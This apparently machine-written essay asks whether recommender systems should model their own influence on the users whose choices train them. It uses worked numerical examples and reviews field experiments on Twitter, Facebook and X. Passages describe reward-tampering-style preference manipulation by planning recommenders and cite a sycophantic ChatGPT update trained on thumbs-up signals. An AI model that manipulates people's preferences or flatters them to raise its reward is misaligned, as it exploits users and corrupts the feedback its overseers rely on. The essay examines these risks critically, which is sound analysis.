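# Whether AI recommendation systems should account for their own influence on the people they learn from

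## How recommenders learn from choices they have influenced

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that selects or ranks options for a person and learns from how people respond. Social media feeds, online shops, streaming services, search engines and navigation apps all use recommenders. People respond after seeing a recommender's suggestions, so it learns partly from behaviour it has changed. Whether it should account for this influence is partly a statistical question about how well it estimates what people want, and partly an ethical question about whether it may use its power to change what they want.

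Most recommenders score items to decide what to show. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes a function s(u, i, c) that estimates the value of recommending item i to user u in context c, such as the time of day or the device. The system scores a large set of candidates and shows the highest in descending order. In the models that came to dominate during the Netflix Prize, a contest in predicting film ratings that ran from 2006 to 2009, each user and each item had a list of some 20 to 100 numbers. The score was the inner product of the two lists, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. Neural networks now produce the lists, but the standard design still compares them in much the same way.

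The numbers come from records of past behaviour. Few people rate things, so platforms rely mainly on what people do. Netflix uses which titles a member starts, finishes and gives a thumbs up. YouTube says its signals include watch and search history, subscriptions, likes, dislikes, "not interested" clicks and satisfaction surveys, and that its system learns from over 80 billion signals a day. In notes published with the code of its For You feed, X (2026) lists fifteen actions, from liking a post to blocking its author. A model predicts the probability that a user will take each action on a candidate post, and a weighted sum of these probabilities gives the post's score. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights.

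Operators retrain their models often, because a model fitted to last month's behaviour predicts today's less well. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, measured this on data from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Accuracy fell quickly while a model ran without updates and recovered sharply after each one. ByteDance engineers had already built a system to address this problem. In *Monolith*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) objected that ordinary software kept training and serving separate, so a model could not learn from customer feedback in real time. But operators cannot tell from a fall in accuracy why behaviour changed. New items arrive and people's interests shift, but earlier recommendations may also have caused some of the change.

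Recommendations affect people's choices, those choices become training data, and the retrained system makes the next recommendations. *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo et al., 2025) treats this feedback loop as the core of coevolution, a wider process in which people and AI algorithms continuously influence each other. Librarians and friends have always influenced choices too, but according to the paper, recommenders differ in degree because they are everywhere online, tailor suggestions closely, record suggestions and responses, retrain with little human oversight, and deal with vast numbers of users and products.

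Recommenders and their users can influence each other even when nobody's tastes change. In 2017, navigation apps sent drivers off congested highways into Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, and the traffic trapped residents in their driveways. These apps use travel times to suggest routes, and those times depend on the routes drivers took after the previous suggestions.

An AI assistant that learns from users' reactions also influences what it learns from, since it selects the answer users react to, and their reactions help train its successor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a coding assistant whose developers turn users' responses into rewards and can release a retrained version every five hours. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that added users' thumbs up and thumbs down as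 a reward signal. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please.

### One listener, one album, two rounds

The following example of this loop uses invented numbers and simplifies the rules of a simulation in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026). In the simulation, a user picks from the recommended list with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chooses independently among items the user already knows about. The system retrains on the resulting choices after each period.

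Suppose that Ana knows ten albums and likes them equally. Her unaided choice, the album she would choose if the system recommended nothing, is equally likely to be any of the ten. The adoption rate is one half, and the system can recommend one album. It has no data on Ana yet, so it recommends album A because A is popular.

In the first 100 sessions, Ana follows the suggestion 50 times. In the other 50 she chooses for herself and plays every album, including A, five times. The log now holds 55 plays of A and five of each other album. After retraining, the system rates A eleven times as attractive as any other album, so it recommends A again. The second 100 sessions go the same way, which doubles the system's evidence for A even though Ana's tastes have not changed. The log then holds 110 plays of A and ten of each other album, whereas unaided choice would have produced 20 plays of each.

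A test of predictive accuracy would not reveal the problem. If a model predicts a 55% chance that Ana will play A next, that prediction is accurate as long as the system keeps recommending A, and is wrong only as an estimate of what she would do without the recommendation.

The loop also doesn't have to keep intensifying. In this example it stabilizes immediately, and *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) identifies several things that would stop it on a real platform, such as built-in diversification, the limited hours in a day and the influence of friends and family.

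### Three effects in one log

Discussions of the loop often run together three effects that call for different remedies.

The simplest distortion arises because people can respond only to what reaches them. If Ana has never heard of an eleventh album and the system never shows it to her, she won't play it. De Pasquale and colleagues call this exposure bias. A missing response may mean that the person wasn't interested, or only that they never saw the item.

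A recommendation also changes the choice a person makes now. In the first round, it added 45 plays to the ten that A would have had anyway. Items near the top of the page draw attention whatever their merit, and the other items shown beside an item also affect whether people choose it. *The Relevance of Item-Co-Exposure For Exposure Bias Mitigation* (2024) reports that showing an item beside more popular or less popular alternatives can significantly bias later recommendations. X's feed model is designed to score each post without reference to the other candidates, which keeps scores consistent and lets the system store and reuse them.

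Finally, repeated recommendations may cause a preference shift, which is a lasting change in what a person wants rather than a momentary change in what they pick. Suppose that 55 plays of A make Ana like it more, so that her unaided share for A rises from 10% to 20%. She then plays A 60 times in the second round instead of 55. But she would also play it 60 times if her tastes stayed the same and her adoption rate for suggestions rose to about 56%, and the counts for the other nine albums would match too. The two cases leave identical records unless the log marks which plays began with the suggestion. Pedreschi and colleagues complain that the available data typically describe what users chose but not the recommendations that came before.

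Stray and colleagues stress the last effect. They describe a loop with three links: what people engage with affects what the system shows, what it shows affects what they think, and what they think affects what they engage with. A study that finds a narrow feed has examined only the first link and hasn't shown that anyone thinks differently. But the recommender's influence is a problem for its learning even if nobody's thinking changes. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) distinguishes shifts in users' preferences from bias in the recommender's data, and notes that the bias can arise while preferences stay fixed. This happens in Ana's first two rounds.

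Much of machine learning relies on the assumption that training examples are drawn independently from one fixed source and that the model will later be used on examples from the same source. All three effects violate this assumption in different ways.

Even if users' preferences are stable, the previous version of a recommender affects the training data by selecting which items users see. The system has to score every pairing of user and item, but it has responses mostly for pairings that an earlier version selected. Those responses are also not independent samples, because the results of one round determine which items users are shown in the next.

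A recommendation can change the choice that the system learns from. Ana plays A in 55% of sessions when the system suggests it and in 10% when it doesn't, so "the probability that Ana plays A" has no single value without specifying what the system showed her.

A recommender can help shift the preferences it estimates. Data collected before the shift then describe the person's earlier tastes. Collecting more of the same data does not solve this problem, and neither does correcting perfectly for which items the person was shown.

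*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) makes similar distinctions for automated decisions in general, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) connects each loop to the bias it can produce. A loop that changes which outcomes can be observed can leave part of the population underrepresented in the data. A loop that changes the outcome itself produces measurement bias, because the recorded response no longer accurately reflects what the designer meant to record. The mathematical study of such cases is called performative prediction, where deploying a model changes the outcomes it predicts.

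### Four ways to account for influence

"Accounting for" a recommender's influence can mean four things, and people who disagree about whether a recommender should do it often have different meanings in mind.

Measuring influence means estimating its size. The cleanest method is to give comparable groups different recommendations and compare what they do. Pedreschi and colleagues cite a Twitter experiment, documented by Huszár and colleagues, in which one group saw posts from accounts they followed, newest first, while another got the personalised timeline. The difference between the groups estimates the effect of personalisation. For Ana, the estimate would be 45 plays per hundred sessions. A company can measure influence without changing its recommender, but it has to withhold the recommendations being tested from some people. According to *Social Physics* (2026), such systems often operate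 at scale with no untreated control group.

Correction removes the effect of influence from the data, so that the system learns something closer to unaided choice. In a corrected log, Ana's ten albums would be level again. *The Relevance of Item-Co-Exposure* does this with discrete choice models, a family of statistical models that treat a click as a choice from the particular set of items on display, so the designer has to record everything the user saw, including what the user passed over. When tested on real people's choices, these models reduced exposure bias effectively, but only the versions that let an item's appeal depend on the items shown with it handled competition between items well. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) counts a model as resistant to exposure bias if the pattern of exposure does not affect the rankings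 it reaches in the long run, but adds that those rankings may still be wrong for other reasons.

Anticipating means predicting what people will choose given the recommendation, with its influence included. Here 55% is the correct figure for Ana. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a worked case from a code editor that suggests a programmer's next edit. In their simplified version the model earns 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 if the programmer rejects it, and gets nothing for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

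0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so it pays to show the suggestion exactly when p exceeds 25%. The p in this formula is the chance of acceptance once the suggestion is on the screen. What the programmer would have typed without it does not enter. Feeds do something similar, since YouTube judges a video by whether viewers watch it, ignore it or click "not interested" when the system recommends it. In this narrow sense many deployed recommenders already anticipate their influence on the immediate choice, without ever estimating it as a separate quantity. Predicting how today's recommendation will alter next month's choices is a much bigger undertaking.

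Planning means choosing recommendations for the influence they will have. De Pasquale and colleagues set out what this would involve. They give the user an internal state x, which can stand for opinions or tastes, and let the next state depend on the present one and on the recommendation y:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), y(t)).

Anyone who knows f can predict how a sequence of recommendations will affect the user and choose the sequence accordingly. De Pasquale and colleagues have benign goals in mind, such as keeping the range of content that people see from narrowing over time. They also note that designers have not traditionally built recommenders this way, and that methods for learning such long-run strategies remain largely experimental. A recommender that plans ahead might offer Ana an unfamiliar album that she will skip today because it predicts that she will come to like it after a few hearings.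 Depending on its incentives, it could also use the same method to steer her towards whichever albums earn the platform most.

These policies have different targets. For the same listener and album, a correcting system aims at 10% and an anticipating system at 55%, and each can be accurate about its own target. A planning system treats both figures as changeable. The question is therefore whether a recommender should measure its influence, correct for it, anticipate it, or plan around it.

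## The argument for modelling the influence, premise by premise

The usual case for making a recommender account for its own influence has five premises:

1. Recommendations change what people choose.
2. Those choices become training data.
3. A learner that treats them as unaided choices reaches wrong conclusions about what people want.
4. These errors harm users or defeat the purpose of the system.
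5. A system that models its influence does better than one that ignores it.

*Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) defends a version of this argument. It objects that standard recommenders implicitly treat the numbers representing a viewer's preferences as fixed, and it calls for designers to model explicitly how the system and its users change each other. But "modelling the influence" can mean measuring, correcting, anticipating or planning, and the premises do not support all four equally.

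### Two options and a push of 15 points

Suppose people choose between options A and B. Without a recommendation, 48% choose A and 52% choose B. Recommending either option adds 15 points to its share. The system is meant to recommend whatever most people would choose for themselves, so it should end up recommending B. It treats the choices in its log as if its recommendations had not affected them, and recommends the option with the larger share.

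If the system starts by recommending A, it records 63% for A and keeps recommending it. If it starts with B, it records 67% for B and keeps recommending B. Either way, the data appear to confirm the recommendation, and the outcome depends only on which option the system recommended first.

A correcting system subtracts 15 points from the share of the option it recommended. It computes a share of 48% after recommending A, so it switches to B, where it computes 52% and stays. This works only if its estimate of the push is within two points of the truth, which is half of B's lead. If the estimate is below 13 points, a system that recommends A never switches. An estimate of 12, for example, gives A a share of 51%. If the estimate is above 17, the system switches every round, because it computes a share below 50% for whichever option it recommended.

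An anticipating system can choose B without knowing the size of the push, by trying each option for a while and comparing the results, 67% for B against 63% for A. This works only because both options gain equally from a recommendation. If A had a more enticing cover and gained 20 points, the results would be 68% for A and 67% for B. The anticipating system would then choose A, while a system that corrected each option's result for its own push would still choose B.

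Now suppose the system started by recommending A and ran uncorrected for a year, which raised A's unaided share by seven points, to 55%. A's logged share is 70%. The operator installs the correction, which subtracts 15 points and gives 55%. This figure accurately measures what people now want, so the system keeps recommending A. Had the operator installed the same correction a year earlier, the system would have switched to B. The operator can't tell from the corrected figure that the recommendations caused the seven-point rise, and would need a comparison group to find out. Whether the system should have caused the rise is a question about planning that no correction can answer.

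### Whether a small influence matters

The claim that recommendations change choices justifies only measuring the effect, since it may be too small to act on. The influence also extends beyond clicks. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) cites a 2013 study which found that a rating displayed by the system can act as an anchor and influence the ratings consumers give. An operator therefore can't avoid the influence just by asking people for their opinions instead of watching what they do.

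Field experiments are needed to measure how large the influence is on real platforms. Whether it counts as small depends on the gap between the options. The uncorrected system keeps recommending A whenever A's unaided share plus the push exceeds 50%. If A's unaided share is 48%, a push of just over two points is enough.

The same arithmetic shows that the damage is limited. If the push is three points, the system can get stuck only on an option that more than 47% of people would have chosen anyway. A small influence can make the system wrong about which option is more popular only when the two are close. This is a good defence of the uncorrected system as long as tastes don't change. It is weaker if each recommendation also shifts tastes a little, because those shifts can add up over a year while the momentary push stays the same size.

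If choices become training data, the data include the effect of the recommendation, so correction and anticipation also become relevant.

Most recommenders fit this claim by design, but not every AI system does. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes the initial training of a language model on human text as "consequence-blind", because nothing the model does affects that text. This stops being true once the training data include text or reactions that the model has influenced. Tailoring a model to each user doesn't remove the influence, according to *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025); it only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones.

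### Why retraining and accuracy are not enough

The third premise is the one that supports correction, and it holds only if the designer wants to know what people would choose unaided. A shop that recommends A and is deciding how many copies to stock needs the 63% figure, because it would run out if it planned for 48%.

Frequent retraining helps when the world changes, as the measurements at ByteDance showed. It does not correct errors caused by the system's own influence, though engineers often say it will fix any error. A system that recommends A and retrains every hour will record 63% every hour, because more frequent updates do not supply observations of what happens when it doesn't recommend A. In a simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, a recommender served two groups of users and was retrained after every round. People who received no recommendation left the platform,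 and new users replaced them. The system settled into a biased state and stayed there, even though the make-up of the users was initially unbiased.

Correcting for a recommendation's influence has a limit, because what people choose unaided is not the same as what they want. Trattner (2026), in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*, describes someone who spends two weeks reading about an illness because a friend is being tested for it. The results are reassuring and the reader moves on, but the feed may keep showing material about the illness. People finish videos because they enjoy them, because the videos frighten them, or because they are checking whether the content is true, and watch time alone can't reliably separate these reasons. Subtracting the effect of the recommendation would not separate them either.

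Trattner would let people correct the system directly. In October 2026 Meta announced controls that let Facebook users describe their interests in their own words, but the company combines these instructions with its existing signals. Trattner thinks that a request to pause a topic should hold for its stated period, whatever the person clicks on in the meantime. This rule is sensible because those clicks are partly a response to what the feed kept showing.

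A model can predict well and still do harm, which counts against the further objection that a recommender only has to predict well and should be changed only to improve its predictions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, then treats only the patients predicted to live longest. Fast-growing tumours shorten life, so patients who have them lose the treatment. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is withholding it from the people it would have helped. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and the gap in survival between the two groups widens. This harm improves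 the model's score on the standard measure of how well it separates patients who survive from those who don't.

Conversely, if doctors successfully treat the patients a model flags as likely to have heart attacks, fewer of those patients will have heart attacks and the model will look worse. A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it was useless for deciding on treatment, because using it changed nothing.

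These theorems, which simulations support, cover a simplified setting with one yes-or-no patient feature, and hospitals differ from recommendation feeds. But the point applies to any system whose predictions affect what happens next. Its accuracy may fall because it is helping people or rise because it is harming them, so someone has to measure how deployment affected people to tell which is happening.

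### From error to harm

The step from error to harm is the weakest part of the argument, because people often treat it as obvious. Suppose 100 people are choosing between A and B, and whichever option the system recommends, 15 people who would have chosen the other switch to it. The "wrong" recommendation then diverts no more people from their unaided choice than the right one. If the people who switch hardly cared which option they chose, neither recommendation does them much harm.

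So the premise needs support from outside the choice data. That support might be that people who switch to A regret it, that the system was supposed to report what is popular, or that B's maker loses sales because of an accident of timing. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* similarly concedes that language models' influence on people is not necessarily harmful or irreversible.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) shows how harm could arise and stay hidden. In its model, a platform can adjust one property of its content and observe how long people stay, but not how much they benefit. With one range of available content, time spent and benefit rise together, so maximising engagement also serves users. With another, time spent rises while benefit falls, and the platform would see engagement improve steadily until the user abruptly quit.

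This is a good reason to measure whether people are better off as well as what they click on. It is a weaker reason to correct for the recommender's influence, because the platform's mistake in this model is to treat time spent as a sign of benefit. A platform could estimate exactly how much its recommendations add to viewing time and still make that mistake.

### Advice to a person who learns from it

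The final premise is comparative, so it needs cases in which modelling the influence leads to a different and better recommendation. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) gives one. A doctor has to estimate a patient's risk, and an algorithm selects which tests the doctor will use. The algorithm has the correct weight for each test. The doctor makes the final estimate using their own beliefs about the weights, which may be wrong.

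Let aᵢ be the true weight of test i and hᵢ the weight that the doctor gives it. If the doctor's estimate for an average patient is right, the expected squared error is

sum of aᵢ² over the tests left out + sum of (aᵢ − hᵢ)² over the tests used.

A doctor who leaves out a test loses the information in it, but a doctor who uses it may misjudge how much weight it deserves. The test is therefore worth using only if that error is smaller than the weight it deserves.

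In their example, three tests have true weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but the doctor believes they are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. An algorithm that ignored the doctor's beliefs would select all three tests, for an error of 0.2525. Using no tests would give a smaller error of 0.14. The best choice for a single patient is to leave out the first test, although it is the most informative, and use the other two, which reduces the error to 0.0925.

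The answer changes if the doctor learns. Suppose that using a test once teaches the doctor its true weight. With all three tests, the error is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero for every later one. With only the second and third tests, it is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for each later one, because the doctor never learns to read the first test. After two patients, using only two tests still gives a lower total error, 0.1825 compared with 0.2525. After three patients, its total rises to 0.2725, so using all three tests is better.

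Noti and colleagues generalise this with a patience parameter δ, between 0 and 1, so that each patient counts δ times as much as the one before. In the example, teaching becomes the better policy once δ exceeds 0.64. They prove that the algorithm can achieve the best result by selecting the same tests every time. As δ increases, or as the doctor learns faster, the best selection becomes more informative. When δ is high enough, it is the most informative set that the limit on the number of tests allows.

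This supports the premise awkwardly, because the most informative set is also the one the algorithm would have selected if it had ignored the doctor. Anticipating how the doctor will use the tests today is valuable when there are few patients or the case is urgent. Over a long series, however, an algorithm that anticipates only today's response does worse than one that ignores the doctor, so a partial model of influence can be worse than none. Planning for the doctor's learning as well brings the algorithm back to the set it would have selected by ignoring the doctor.

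Small errors in the model of the doctor's beliefs do little harm, because they lead the algorithm to confuse only tests of nearly equal value. The same is true in the A/B example, where the tolerance is only two points because A and B are almost equally popular.

The result depends on there being a right answer. Each test has a true weight, the doctor's beliefs move towards it, and the algorithm and the doctor have the same goal, which is accurate estimates. With tastes, no comparable fact makes 55% for A more correct than 48%. Even in this setting, Noti and colleagues find no formal distinction between simplifying a problem for someone and manipulating them.

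### Accurate recommendations that bore people

Samsun Knight's *Engagement-based curation and the evolution of taste* (*Journal of Cultural Economics*, 2026) models taste, where there is no right answer for people to learn. Its central assumption is that enjoyment of a style first rises with exposure and then falls. People need to hear an unfamiliar kind of music several times before they appreciate it, and they tire of it if they hear it too often.

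Knight, in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, illustrates this with hip-hop. Imagine that a recommender had controlled how people discovered music in 1978. It tries some early hip-hop on listeners who are used to disco and funk. Few of them like it on first hearing, so the system stops recommending it, and nobody hears enough to develop the taste. The system's prediction that they wouldn't like it was accurate. However, human curators were also slow to accept hip-hop, and radio stations played little of it for years.

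Knight identifies two ways for a curator to go wrong. One curator doesn't realise that its past recommendations affect present tastes, and takes high engagement as proof of high quality. It ends up in what economists call a self-confirming equilibrium, where its beliefs are false but all the evidence it gathers supports them. According to *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026), the rate at which this curator tries new things eventually falls to zero. It may also alternate between two poor choices, playing a good item until the listener is sick of it and a bad one just often enough to confirm that it is bad. It never learns that the listener would enjoy the good item again after a break.

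The other curator accurately models how familiarity works but plans only for short-term engagement. It also explores too little, because the benefits of a new taste arrive after its planning horizon ends. Knight thinks this describes real platforms, which generally run their tests for weeks or months while tastes develop over years. So to make good recommendations, a system has to model its influence and also plan for results far enough in the future.

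The best-known result is that the listener's long-run welfare rises at first and then falls as Knight adds random noise to the curator's predictions. A moderate amount of noise gives the listener a break from overplayed items and a chance to hear unfamiliar ones, but too much discards information. Dolan reports that Knight checked the proofs with 1,000 simulated trials.

This is a problem for the premise that modelling influence is better than ignoring it, because noise helps without any model of influence. Salvador (2026) points out in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* that a platform could also add variety deliberately instead of relying on mistakes. Knight recommends longer evaluation periods and an explicit account of how past recommendations built up familiarity, but ranks a commitment to more exploration above both. The model contains no data from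 listeners, and it does not show that Spotify or Netflix is boring anyone. It predicts that systems built for short-term engagement will bore people faster than human curators do. A platform could test this prediction, though a full test would take years.

### The case for ignorance

A critic can accept that recommenders misread people and that this does harm, but still think recommenders are safer if they don't model their own influence. An uncorrected system's mistakes don't go in any particular direction. In the A/B example, it stays with whichever option came first. It doesn't tend to favour options that are easy to push, because it has no estimate of which ones those are.

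If the system can predict its own influence, its mistakes will favour the options people are easiest to sway towards. When recommending A added 20 points and recommending B added 15, the anticipating system chose A for this reason. Suppose the system now plans a year ahead and predicts that a year of recommending A will raise the share of people who would choose it without a recommendation to 55%. Acceptance of A will then reach 75%, and the system will count the change in people's tastes as a success. A function that predicts how recommendations change people is also what an operator would need to change them for profit. Once it exists, a later owner or a more powerful optimiser can use it, whatever its designers intended.

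People on both sides of the debate recognise this danger. Dean and colleagues, who want more modelling, warn that systems trained by trial and error on simulated users pursue their rewards aggressively and can manipulate preferences without anyone intending it, even when the simulator allows for the recommender's effect on viewers. *On preference manipulation in reward learning processes* treats such cases as a form of reward tampering, in which a system raises its score by interfering with whatever produces the score. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* accepts that a predictor which ignores its own consequences will be miscalibrated, but suggests that ignoring them probably makes it easier to align with its designers' intentions. On this view, easier alignment justifies the bad estimates. Knight's results suggest that the harm from those estimates may be modest, since a little randomness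 recovers some of the lost welfare without giving the system any information about how to change people.

The argument is strong, but it assumes that a system can't exploit its influence without modelling it. A system can also learn to do so by trial and error. If it is rewarded for next year's listening, it may settle on A because recommending A has earned more reward in the past, without representing anyone's tastes. The protection against this is a score that ignores long-term effects, but an operator who also chooses not to measure those effects can't tell when the protection has failed.

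The objection has little force against measuring, because a separate team can measure how recommendations change people without passing the results to the model that ranks items. Correction does give the learner an estimate of the influence, but only to subtract it. A system that subtracted each option's own push would gain nothing from choosing the more persuasive option. It could still gain from changing people's tastes, because the correction counts the whole 55% as genuine. The objection has its full force against planning, unless the designer can find a score that does not improve when people change to suit the system. Neither the recorded share nor the corrected share in the A/B example is such a score.

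## Evidence from deployed systems and simulations

The first two premises of the argument are the factual claims that recommendations change what people choose and that those choices train the system that makes the next recommendations. Researchers test these claims with randomised field experiments and with simulations, in which a program takes the place of the users. Simulations can cover years of retraining, so they help researchers work out what repeated retraining might add. But their designers have to decide beforehand how people will respond to a recommendation, so only experiments can show whether recommendations change people.

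### Experiments on real people

A recommender can affect what people see, what they do and what they believe, and the evidence gets weaker in that order.

The evidence on what people see is very strong. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár et al., 2021) documents a Twitter experiment with a control group of nearly two million daily active accounts. It reports that personalisation amplified the mainstream political right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries.

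Experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election also looked at behaviour and belief. Academics working with Meta, which owns both platforms, randomly assigned more than 20,000 users of each to either keep the algorithmic feed or switch to a chronological one for three months (Guess and colleagues, 2023). *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the switch substantially changed the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Other experiments in the same collaboration cut back reshared posts or posts from politically like-minded sources. These changes didn't affect attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

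Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, object that Guess and colleagues did not account for temporary emergency changes Facebook made to its algorithm after the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Their criticism is mainly about how much misinformation the algorithm shows, but it affects any comparison with Facebook's usual feed, because the control group wasn't using the usual feed for the whole study.

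Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, ran four experiments with 8,883 people on a website that imitated YouTube and used recommendations scraped from it. In three of the experiments, people answered questions about their political views and came back a week later to watch up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, they chose the next from four suggestions. For one group, three of the four generally took the same side as the video just watched, while for the other group the suggestions were evenly split between the two sides. The fourth experiment assigned people to fixed sequences of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more so.

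In the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and for how long, but barely changed their attitudes. The questionnaires could detect a change, since the opening video, which the researchers assigned at random, did affect the attitudes of moderates. However, people watched for only 23 minutes on average. The experiments also did not test what happens when a system learns from people it has influenced, because the suggestions depended on the last video but the system did not retrain on anyone's choices.

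Liu and colleagues cite a study in which Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave automated YouTube accounts the viewing histories of real users. When an account with an extremist history switched to moderate videos, its recommendations soon became moderate too. Past choices shape later recommendations, but their effect can wear off quickly if the person starts choosing differently.

### The experiment on X

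An experiment on X did find changes in belief. In 2023, X let users choose between a chronological and an algorithmic feed. Gauthier and colleagues asked active US users which feed they had been using, then paid them to use one of the two, picked at random, for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished the study, 24% had started on the chronological feed, so the study tested the effect of switching the algorithm on for them and of switching it off for the other 76%.

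A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in each feed for several hundred participants. The algorithmic feed had 58% fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological one and 27% more from political activists. It had about 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal ones.

Switching the algorithm on made people engage more with X, and 11.7% of them followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The switch also made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, opinions shifted by 0.12 standard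 deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). The algorithm had no measurable effect on party loyalty, on how people felt about the other party or on their satisfaction with life.

Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these opinions. A small sample can't explain this, because the group that switched it off was three times as large as the group that switched it on.

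Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is the accounts people follow. The algorithm shows users posts from conservative activists, some users follow those activists, and a chronological feed then keeps showing their posts. To check this, the researchers compared the chronological feeds of people who had started on that setting. The feeds of those the experiment had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had never switched. Following these accounts may also explain why Meta's users didn't change their views when they left the algorithmic feed. Alternatively, people who choose a chronological feed may be different to begin with. The results hold after adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics, but the researchers can't rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger wish for control.

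If the explanation is right, researchers can't measure a recommender's full influence with the obvious method, which is to switch it off for a random group and see what changes. A person's list of followed accounts already reflects earlier recommendations, so their behaviour on a chronological feed isn't their unaided choice. The experiment would measure the effect the recommender is still having but miss any lasting changes it has already made.

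Another study on X found an effect on feelings in only ten days. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports two experiments on a total of 1,256 people whose feeds the researchers reordered. One, with 727 participants, tested the effect of showing fewer posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and the other, with 529, tested the effect of showing more. Each experiment had its own control group. Seeing fewer such posts made people feel warmer towards the opposing party, and seeing more made them feel colder. Both shifts were just over two degrees on a thermometer scale from 0 to 100, according to the paper's abstract.

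Gauthier and colleagues found no such effect after people used X's own algorithm for seven weeks. The results are compatible because the reordering experiment targeted one kind of post that its designers expected to matter, while X's algorithm changed many things at once. The reordering experiment shows that a feed can affect people's feelings, but not whether any platform's feed does so now.

The experiments support the first premise for immediate choices. Different recommendations lead people to watch different videos, follow different accounts and spend more or less time on a platform. The evidence that recommendations change preferences is weaker. Even in the X experiment, where the algorithmic feed had less than half as many posts from news organisations, opinions moved by about an eighth of a standard deviation, and only when the feed was switched in one direction.

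### What short experiments miss

These null results cover periods of between 23 minutes and three months, and Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from longer exposure. A short experiment could miss a slow drift in opinion. If a feed moved opinions by 0.01 standard deviations a week, the total after seven weeks would be 0.07, which is within the margin of error of the X experiment. After two years at the same rate, it would exceed one standard deviation. The drift might equally level off after a month, and a seven-week study can't distinguish between these possibilities.

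The timing of an experiment may matter as much as its length. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a model to estimate how a chronological feed would affect engagement in different months. The feed would reduce engagement on average but increase it in about a third of the months. Depending on when it started, a study lasting a few weeks could therefore find an increase even though the average effect is a decrease. The model lets users see only accounts they have already retweeted, so it leaves out the discovery of new accounts, which may explain the algorithm's lasting effect in the X experiment.

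Studies without randomisation can cover longer periods. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) examines three changes to the ranking of Facebook's News Feed, including a 2021 update that reduced the visibility of political and civic news. It uses earlier data to forecast how much political content people would have seen without each change, and compares the forecast with what they saw over the next one to four years. The estimated effects on the number of political posts were below 1% and not statistically significant until the third year. However, a forecast can't separate the effects of the ranking changes from those of other political events in the same period as well as a control group can.

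Even a long randomised experiment on viewers can miss a change in what people post. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking rewards some messages, so people learn what spreads and gradually change what is available to everyone. Suppose angry posts get more attention on a ranked feed, so people learn to write angrier ones. Users in a chronological control group see angrier posts too, because they follow people who write for the ranked feed. Subtracting one group's results from the other's cancels out this effect. The experiment also can't show how people would change their posts in response to the experimental feed, because they have no reason to write differently for a few thousand participants scattered across the platform.

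In the blog *Never Met a Science*, Munger goes further and argues that audience feedback to producers is by far the largest effect of social media. That conclusion comes from a model of supply and demand, and Clementson's article is a commentary. Munger and Clementson explain why the viewer experiments can't settle the matter, but don't establish how large the effect on supply is.

Producers learn from which posts get a response. Stanford University (2026) describes a study of X that found users were more likely to engage with posts they disagreed with than with posts they agreed with. Ranking by engagement therefore steers feeds towards content that provokes outrage, which affects Democrats disproportionately, according to Bonk (2026). A system that treats engagement as approval will wrongly learn that users want such content, and so will anyone who writes posts to get engagement.

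### A field experiment on what retraining adds

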